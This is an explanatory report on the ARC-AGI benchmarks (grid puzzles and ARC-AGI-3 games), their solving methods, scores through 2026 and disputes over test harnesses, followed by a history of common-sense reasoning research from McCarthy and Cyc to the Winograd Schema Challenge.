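Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to meet these conditions. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles that each have a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three, showing a "before" and an "after". The solver must infer the rule that connects them and has two attempts to draw the "after" grid for a new "before". Grids are up to 30 by 30 cells, with ten possible colours. Every puzzle has a different rule, but the rules draw only on core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children normally have before the age of four.

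One of the easiest puzzles uses a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in each row. In the "after" grid, each row is a single colour. The following version has three examples.

| | Position of the grey cell (top, middle and bottom row) | Colour of the row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | right, centre, left | green, yellow, red |
| Example 2 | left, centre, left | red, yellow, red |
| Example 3 | centre, right, centre | yellow, green, yellow |
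| Test | right, left, centre | ? |

After the first example, the colour could depend on the row or on the position of the grey cell. In the second example the top row turns red instead of green, so the row alone does not decide the colour. The middle row has been yellow both times, though, and might always be yellow. The third example rules this out because its middle row turns green. The position of the grey cell explains all nine rows: left gives red, centre gives yellow and right gives green. The answer to the test is therefore green, red, yellow.

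Even this rule can be extended in more than one way. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a puzzle generator that extends it to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. That fits the examples, but a solver who had seen only three-column grids would have little reason to think of it.

ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025 with the same format as ARC-AGI-1. Its designers removed puzzles that a program could solve by trying huge numbers of rules, and the new puzzles usually combine two or more rules. Non-experts tried all of them, and at least two people solved each one. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) puts the average person's accuracy at 76% on ARC-AGI-1 and 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

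### How machines solve them

A language model can predict the answer grid directly. The software writes each colour as a digit, and the model continues the text with the digits of the missing grid. This takes one step, but it doesn't show whether the model has found the right rule.

Program search provides a check, because the system looks for a short program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid, then runs that program on the test. For the puzzle above, the program would find the column of the grey cell in each row and fill the row with the matching colour. Early systems tried every combination of ready-made operations up to a certain length. With 100 operations there are a million programs of three steps and a trillion of six, so this approach fails on puzzles that need long programs. Newer systems ask a language model for promising programs. As *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*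 (2026) explains, a system called SOAR also trains its model on its own attempts. A program that gives the wrong output for one puzzle is still a correct solution to some other puzzle, so failed attempts can be used for training too. SOAR solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the yearly competition, has observed that direct prediction and program search tend to solve different puzzles.

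In test-time training, the system briefly trains a neural network on the puzzle itself. If a puzzle has three examples, the software can make three practice problems by hiding each example in turn and training the network to predict it from the other two. Rotating and reflecting the grids turns these into 24, and swapping colours makes many more. The winners of the 2024 and 2025 competitions both used this method, changing some of their networks' weights for every puzzle. CompressARC is an extreme version with only 76,000 weights and no earlier training, so it starts from random weights on each puzzle. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

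A refinement loop tests a candidate solution, uses the result to improve it and repeats. The company Poetiq built one around commercial models. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the model writes code for a puzzle, the system runs and checks the code, and the model fixes the errors. The system also combines several independent runs. Chollet and colleagues report that the loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but the cost rose from $0.81 to $31 a puzzle.

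Loops of this kind need something to test against, and ARC puzzles provide examples for this. But passing the test does not show which rule is right, since all four rules for abc would pass.

### Inside a 2026 competition entry

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open system that combines several of these methods and scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Entries have no internet access, so they cannot use GPT or Claude and must run entirely on the hardware provided, in this case four Nvidia L4 processors for twelve hours. If a run covers both of the competition's hidden sets, 240 puzzles in all, it has an average of three minutes per puzzle.

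The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights. Several agents work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing a program for the rule in its own workspace. Another agent, the refiner, then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate answers. Because the agents work independently, one agent's wrong idea does not spread to the others, and the refiner can compare programs that pass the examples but give different answers on the test.

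Much of the work went into making the model fit in memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, it would need about 352 gigabytes, and the four processors have only 96 in total. Frieder removed some of the model's "experts" (blocks of weights used only for some inputs) and stored the rest at three bits per weight. At three bits, even the full model would need only about 66 gigabytes. Such coarse rounding damages a model, so the compressed version was trained further to imitate the original.

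Other parts save time. A small, fast model predicts the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all at once. The software keeps each agent's session while its code runs, so the model does not have to reprocess everything afterwards. A recorder saves the agents' exact output for use in later training. One submission used weights from reinforcement learning.

Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. Writing and testing programs is not enough by itself. Trelis reports in *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code* that two people spent three months on that approach and scored 1.67% on ARC-AGI-2. The basic idea was much the same, so most of the difference between the two results probably comes from a stronger model and better engineering.

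### A solver with no neural network

AlexNot takes the opposite approach. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built it without any neural network, to find out how far explicit rules could go. It evolves a population of small programs and looks for the one that best compresses the examples. In general terms, such a system minimises

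total length = length of the program + length of the corrections it needs

The grid puzzle above shows the effect. Suppose that correcting the colour of one row takes 6 bits (the lengths are invented).

| Explanation | Program | Rows to correct | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour depends on the grey cell's position | 30 bits | 0 | 0 bits | 30 bits |
| Colour depends on the row | 25 bits | 4 | 24 bits | 49 bits |
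| No rule, just a list of colours | 0 bits | 9 | 54 bits | 54 bits |

AlexNot makes the same trade-off between prior and fit as BPL. It treats a longer program as less probable, and it measures how badly a program fits by the corrections the program needs. To avoid a blind search, it uses pattern-matchers for core knowledge to suggest which programs to try.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. The third-placed entry in the 2025 competition had a similar score, 12.64%, but on hidden puzzles. The 2025 winner cost over 5,000 times as much per puzzle as AlexNot. A person can read every step of AlexNot's reasoning. Combined with the 2025 winner, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which suggests the two systems solve partly different puzzles. But AlexNot still couldn't solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and its designers supplied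 its core knowledge.

### From 24% to 91%

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The best entry in the 2024 competition solved about 54% of the private puzzles, short of the 85% needed for the grand prize. Shortly afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at low reasoning effort and 88% at high effort on a different hidden set. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten entries from 2026 share a score of 98.5%, so the test no longer separates the best models.

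Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was faster. The benchmark has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for the competition's public leaderboard and to test commercial models, so its puzzles have passed through companies' servers. Scores on the private set determine the prizes, and that set never leaves ARC Prize's control. By February 2026, an individual researcher held the best verified score on the semi-private set, with the method in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026).

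| Date | System | Score | Hidden set | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | 24.03% | Private | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | Semi-private | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | 54% | Semi-private | $31 |
| February 2026 | Land's solver | 72.9% | Semi-private | $38.99 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% | Semi-private | – |
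| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | Semi-private | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | Semi-private | – |
| December 2026 | Fields Model, competition winner | 91.25% | Private | – |

The scores of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 differ by one puzzle out of 120. The competition result is more striking because the entries had to run offline on limited hardware. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams scored above 85% in the results ARC Prize announced on December 4. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first. A network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, above the winning score of 2025.

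These systems now solve far more of the puzzles than the average person who tried them. This is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it might seem because, as Case and Danger point out, the puzzles were meant to test for a bare minimum of the ability to solve new problems, not to detect AGI.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Since a network could solve RAVEN without seeing the puzzles, ARC solvers may also find answers without finding the intended rules. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state the rule along with the answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "inside and outside". GPT-4 had solved only 25% of them in 2023. In the 2025 study, o3 solved 77.1% at medium reasoning effort when it received the grids as digits.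 People, who saw pictures, solved 73.0% on their first attempt.

The researchers sorted the stated rules by hand into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples without capturing it, and those that did not fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted the objects by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer. In another puzzle, the solver has to pick the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest colours and took the second-smallest number among them, which happened to give the right answer.

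When the input was digits, even the best models captured the intended concept considerably less often than people did, so their accuracy overstated how well they had grasped it. With pictures, o3 got only 5.6% of the answers right at medium effort, but a substantial share of its rules were correct, so its accuracy understated what it had grasped. The stated rules seem a reasonable guide to how the models worked, since the answer matched the rule in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

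An unintended rule can still be reasonable. The models received colours as numbers, with no indication that the order of the numbers was meaningless. But a rule that relies on that order is less useful, because it would fail if the colours were renumbered, while "remove the top and bottom objects" would still work. People make a different kind of mistake. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) reconstructed programs that reproduce people's wrong answers, and found that these were often simpler than the correct program. The method never lengthens a program, which could bias this result, but the paper also compared these programs with ones reconstructed in the same way from correct answers.

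*PotARCin* tests whether a model can use a rule in five ways. The model must write the rule as a program, judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it, invent a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before". The paper tested five models from early 2026, mostly at low reasoning effort, on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct answer grid for 84% to 89% of the puzzles. The five models passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles, depending on the model.

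Part of this drop comes from requiring five passes, as in *Continual Learning Exam*. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 59% of the time. But Beger and colleagues also found that models often wrote the correct rule as a program and then contradicted it, which is harder to explain by chance failures on separate tests. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were passed in both runs.

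On 50 puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the models passed all five tests 1% to 8% of the time. A model that passed each test 40% to 60% of the time would get about the same result, so these scores don't imply near-total failure. The researchers kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the ordinary way, and nobody measured how people do on the five tests. The result therefore shows that the models' grasp of new rules was unreliable, but not how far they fall short of people.

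### Familiarity and the hidden puzzles

Models may also do well because they are already familiar with this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) found a sign of this when testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 were reportedly trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and the 2025 competition winner relied heavily on artificial puzzles made for training.

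Scores on the hidden sets are evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that systems memorised the solutions. Memorisation does not explain the score of 91.25%, because nobody could have trained on the private puzzles and an offline system cannot look up the answers. GPT-6.2's 95.8% is slightly weaker evidence, because there is a small risk that semi-private puzzles have leaked. Large-scale memorisation should also produce much higher scores on public puzzles than on hidden ones, but Land's solver scored 76.11% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private one, a difference of about four puzzles.

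A model can be familiar with the format and common types of rule even when the test puzzles are hidden. ARC Prize thinks the public and private puzzles are similar enough for a model to benefit from this "overfitting" without having seen any of the answers, though it cannot tell by how much. In Chollet's formula, such practice increases experience and makes each new rule easier to find. The scores are good evidence that machines can infer rules they have never seen, but they do not measure how efficiently the machines learned to do so. ARC Prize has since switched to unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and plans to use tasks that call for new ideas in ARC-AGI-4.

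## Working out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment

Each puzzle in the first two ARC tests comes with worked examples, and the solver knows that the answer is a grid. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games with no examples. A model receives the instruction "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and learns which controls are available, but it has to work out by playing what the controls do and what counts as winning.

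The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. A player has at most five keys and an undo button, and may also be able to click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. In one public game, cd82, the player has to turn a container the right way and dip it in paint to reproduce a small target picture shown in a corner of the screen.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that describes the games, lists four abilities they require: exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. In cd82, a player explores by pressing each key to see what happens. Modelling means turning those observations into rules, for example that one key turns the container and another dips it. Goal-setting means working out that the goal is to copy the picture in the corner. The player then has to plan the moves in the right order, and change the plan if something unexpected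 happens.

Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also tested pairs of games and considered two too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept the rest hidden, 55 in a semi-private set and 55 in a private one.

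### How the scoring works

ARC Prize measures how few actions a player needs, compared with people. For each completed level,

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the player took. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. The table shows the scores for a level with an invented baseline of 20 actions.

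| Actions taken | (h / a)² | Level score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.00 | 115% (the cap) |
| 20 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 25 | 0.64 | 64% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 25% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4% |

ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the baseline, so 4% is the lowest possible score for a completed level. (The formula printed in the paper squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.)

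A game's score is a weighted average over its levels. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. The game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a five-level game, the weights add up to 15, so a player who completes only the first three levels gets at most (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. The final score is the average across all games.

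A model that completed every level of every game with twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25%. A bonus on one level can make up for a shortfall on another, so a model can score 100% without beating the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize has described a score of 100% as requiring that.

### The people behind the baseline

Almost 500 members of the public played candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game, and half of the attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes. A game qualified if at least two of the roughly ten people who tried it completed every level. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that every game met this standard.

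ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) across the 25 public games. All ten people who tried one of the games completed it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48%.

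ARC Prize originally set the baseline for each level at the second-best human result. It found that this rewarded luck, because in at least one level an early guess could rule out the shortest route. It switched to the median result among players who completed the level, and raised the cap on level scores from 100% to 115% so that one weak level would lower the overall score less.

ARC Prize says the two changes added about half a percentage point to scores. They matter more for a player near human level. If the second-best person needed 15 actions and the median finisher needed 20, a model that took 20 would score 56% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one. The median finisher is still better than the average person who tried, because the baseline for a level excludes people who got stuck on it.

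### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing context, such as retaining the model's hidden reasoning between moves. The table gives scores on the semi-private games.

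| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
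| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page lists one score per model without identifying the harness. Faisal gives scores under both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Faisal also ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first under the standard harness with 81.2%, so the higher scores for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon must come from the Provider Adapter.

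Models tested before June worked under slightly worse conditions. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the prompt changed in June to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models, which would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt may account for some of the rise to 1.5%, but it cannot explain the later increases. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten.

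### How the early models failed

In May, ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 playing games from ARC-AGI-3, on which they had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the most common failure was understanding what an action did but not how it fit into the game. In the game cd82, Opus knew by its fourth move which key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined the two to copy the target picture, and scored zero. In another game, it worked out how to rotate a shape and put it in place, but then pursued the wrong goal of making whole shapes overlap.

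Models also mistook the games for well-known ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. This resembles negative transfer, because a superficial similarity led the model to waste moves testing rules that didn't apply.

Even success could mislead a model. In a game called ka59, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered. It scored 2.04% for the game. The first of seven levels carries 1/28 of the weight, so that score implies a human baseline of about 28 actions:

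(28 / 37)² / 28 ≈ 2.04%

Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it with confidence, even when the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but rarely committed to any. In one game it identified the mirror effect that was the key to the solution, then went back to considering whether the game was Tetris or Tower of Hanoi.

AI coding agents did the first round of this analysis, and people checked the findings. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from a special test mode because the standard run did not return any. The harness may also have caused some of its indecision, because a model that loses its private reasoning after every move has to reconsider old questions unless it has written down the answers.

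### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

GPT-6 Astra turned the games into compact symbolic descriptions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes from its notes. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of two mechanisms and the other numbers are their target lengths. Another note records the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player is facing west and carrying nothing. Others list the coordinates of the control for each operation.

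Notes like these state what each control does and the order in which to use them, information that Opus 4.7 lacked in cd82. They probably helped, but the notation alone doesn't explain Astra's score. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, when it was already using algebraic notation and writing its own equations for reflections. ARC Prize has seen similar notes from other models, though less precise and dense.

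In a separate harness called PRO-LONG, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and Astra built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to model the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its software.

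With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. At that rate, Astra would need about 19 actions for a level that takes the median finisher 40.

Once frontier models understand how a game works, they usually complete it with about as few actions as people do; otherwise, they tend to fail. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because even an AI that could complete a game would need much more trial and error. This was true of earlier programs. StochasticGoose, which won a 2025 preview competition, was a small network that learned which actions changed the screen and tried as many of them as it could, relying on chance to win. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games.

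The comparison favours the model in some ways. Testers had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each game they completed, however many actions they took. They had little reason to think for long before pressing a key when they could just try it and see what it did. The action count also starts with the first move of a game, so it excludes what the model learned in training, which Chollet's formula would include as experience.

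### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI had objected to the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78%. The score puzzled the company because the model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its researchers reviewed the recordings and found two likely causes. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the conversation once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A screen takes up at least 4,096 characters, one for each cell, so the model could see at most about 40 earlier screens.

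OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the model's reasoning and compacting old text instead of dropping it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses these settings in ChatGPT and Codex and argues that tests should use them too.

ARC Prize bases its case for a minimal interface on the results of harnesses that developers built for the games. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one from researchers at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a good score with such a harness may reflect the intelligence of the people who designed it. Scores on the public games are especially unreliable, and to show this ARC Prize released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. One agent's May score of 63.1% on the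 public games, listed on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, is therefore not evidence of general ability.

OpenAI's settings do not have this problem, since they contain nothing about the games. Chollet accepted the distinction in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He said that harnesses built for the benchmark are still not allowed, but that general settings open to every customer are acceptable if testers report them along with the cost. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less equal. The standard harness may also have been unequal, since The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had.

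The Decoder's headline claim is also unreliable, because it compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set is harder. The public games are easier for both people and AI according to the paper, but harder than the semi-private games according to ARC Prize's testing policy.

When GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize published results from both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

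| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Both columns use the same weights and games, so the 36-point difference at maximum effort measures how much Astra's score drops when it can keep only its visible notes. Losing private reasoning may also explain the low score at low effort. A model with no private reasoning has to reason in its visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, while a model at low effort may do some of its reasoning privately and then lose it. ARC Prize has not tested this explanation.

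The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for publicising 99.9% when the standard score was 62.7%. The headline goes too far, because the adapter only lets Astra keep what it has already worked out. The higher score is the better measure of whether a model can discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. Human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their reasoning between moves. The standard score also depends on how well the model decides what to write down for later. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should succeed under the standard conditions as well.

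The choice of harness also affects which company appears to be ahead. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by about two points with the Provider Adapter but trailed it by 11 with the standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon's score fell by almost 48 points without its provider's settings, while Fable 5.2's fell by about 16.

### Open models without an internet connection

ARC Prize's 2026 competition had a separate track for these games, where entries also ran offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won with 72.56% on the private games, and that the track's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

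Frieder's system scored 75.56% on the track's public leaderboard, using one processor for nine hours. It uses short series of actions to test its ideas about a game, then records confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files that remain available when the context fills up. The list of rejected ideas directly addresses GPT-5.5's tendency to reopen questions. The system does not train on the test games, so everything it learns about them is in its context or its files.

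An earlier entry from Tufa Labs, which led the competition at the end of June, used a much smaller model with 27 billion weights. It treated each game as a programming problem, turning the screen into variables and writing Python code to examine them. According to ARC Prize, the team found that its hand-designed tools made the model perform worse, and credited its progress to better base models and to giving the model images as well as text.

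### Costs and limits

Astra's run with a score of 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. If the hidden games are about as hard for people as the public ones, where 42% of attempts succeeded, the cost per completed game was

$12.78 / 0.42 + $5 ≈ $35

so the model cost roughly ten times as much. ARC Prize also offers a more extreme comparison, in which the energy a human brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game. That is not like for like, because the price of a commercial model covers chips, staff and profit as well as electricity.

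ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but not proof of AGI, and said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are deterministic (the same action in the same situation always has the same effect), so a player can often settle a rule with one well-chosen test. Every level also has a fixed goal, and the game shows when the player has reached it. A new employee, by contrast, has to learn from customers who react differently to the same offer, and may have to decide whether a job is finished without any such signal.

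## Common-sense reasoning

The games in ARC-AGI-3 leave out everyday knowledge on purpose, but most ordinary tasks depend on it. Common sense is the knowledge of objects, people and causes that people take for granted, and the ability to reason with it. Davis and Marcus (2015) give examples of questions that require it, such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin.

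In 1959 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the "advice taker", a program with common sense that would store facts as sentences in formal logic and work out what followed from them. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) defines a program as having common sense if it automatically deduces a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it knows and what people tell it.

McCarthy's example is a person sitting at a desk at home who wants to get to the airport. The program is given the facts that the desk and the car are at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk between places at home and drive between places in the county. It deduces that the person can walk to the car, will then be at the car, and can drive from there to the airport. Its conclusion is an instruction to walk to the car. The rules are general because covering each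 journey separately would soon take too many sentences. For example, 100 places form 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs.

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel objected that McCarthy's example left out the hard part, which was picking out the few facts that mattered from the millions a machine might store. The best plan might depend on the time of the flight or the price of a taxi. McCarthy replied that the example illustrated a type of reasoning and was not a practical plan, and he expected larger versions to be easy once the conceptual problems were solved. Bar-Hillel's doubt proved more accurate, since finding the relevant facts remained a major obstacle for decades.

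### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described another obstacle, the frame problem, which is how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. Suppose a robot moves a white cup from a cupboard to a table. Its programmer has given it the rule that an object is at a place after the robot moves it there. The robot can deduce that the cup is on the table, but not that it is still white, because the rule leaves open whether moving an object changes its colour.

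The programmer can add a "frame axiom" stating that moving an object does not change its colour. But most actions don't change most properties, so a robot with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these axioms. With 100 actions and 200 properties, that is nearly 20,000 axioms.

It is much shorter to assume that nothing changes unless there is a reason to think it does. This assumption has exceptions, such as when the robot drops the cup into a pot of paint. Ordinary logic cannot express such an assumption, because a new fact never cancels an earlier conclusion. Researchers developed new logics that allow exceptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

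The robot still has to work out what changes when it takes the cup out of the cupboard. If there is a spoon in the cup, the spoon moves too. A robot that checked only its facts about the cup and the cupboard would miss this, while one that checked everything it knew after every movement would take far too long. Which changes matter also depends on the task. Someone making tea cares that the cup is ready to fill, and someone cleaning the cupboard cares that the shelf is now clear. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that any fact could turn out to be relevant, and considered this a fundamental barrier to explaining thought as computation. People overlook consequences too, so a machine need not be perfect, but it needs some way of deciding what to consider.

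### Writing common sense down

In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, the largest attempt to write common sense down by hand. By 1995 the team had entered about a million rules covering some 100,000 concepts (Lenat, *CYC*, 1995). One rule is that people have to be awake to eat. Another is that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave out such facts because readers already know them.

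Most of these rules have exceptions. People can usually see one another's noses, for instance, but not in the dark. Cyc therefore treats a rule as true by default within certain contexts, and compares the arguments on each side when rules conflict. The team originally gave each rule a numerical certainty, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

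Lenat expected the typing to be temporary. He thought that once Cyc knew enough, it would understand ordinary text and, starting in the mid-1990s, learn the rest largely by reading. Cyc never reached that point. According to Liu's *Cyc*, after 40 years the project had produced 30 million rules and used $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work, with no evidence of general intelligence.

*Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) gives some of the reasons. Nearly all of Cyc's rules were probably true, but nobody knew what share of common sense they covered or how to measure it. Even with the right rule, the program had to avoid following irrelevant ones, which is Bar-Hillel's problem again. Newcomers found the system hard to use, and researchers who needed everyday facts usually turned to sources such as Wikipedia.

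According to Davis, most of the field considered Cyc an elaborate failure, although its customers had kept paying for 30 years. The company behind Cyc had published so few worked examples that outsiders could not tell how well it reasoned. The field's judgment therefore rests more on the lack of public successes than on failed tests.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

Lenat also argued that statistics about which words occur together could not determine what some pronouns refer to. The best-known example comes from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated".

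Hector Levesque later proposed using such pairs to test machine understanding, in what he called the Winograd Schema Challenge. The system gets one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, and must say what the pronoun refers to. A crude rule, such as picking the nearest noun, would be right only half the time because it gives the same answer for both versions. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers the test's history.

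The designers also tried to exclude sentences that a program could solve by matching words. If some women stop taking pills because "they were pregnant", a program only needs to know that pills cannot be pregnant. The sentence about the councilmen seems to require knowing that fear of violence is a reason to refuse a permit. At the only competition, in 2016, the best of six systems scored 58%, not much better than chance.

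Language models overcame the challenge three years later. Such a model can replace the pronoun with each candidate and choose the one that makes the sentence more probable. It chooses the councilmen if "the councilmen feared violence" makes the sentence more probable than "the demonstrators feared violence" does. On the standard set of 273 sentences, the best score rose from 72.5% in May 2019 to 90.1% in November. The November system was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar problems.

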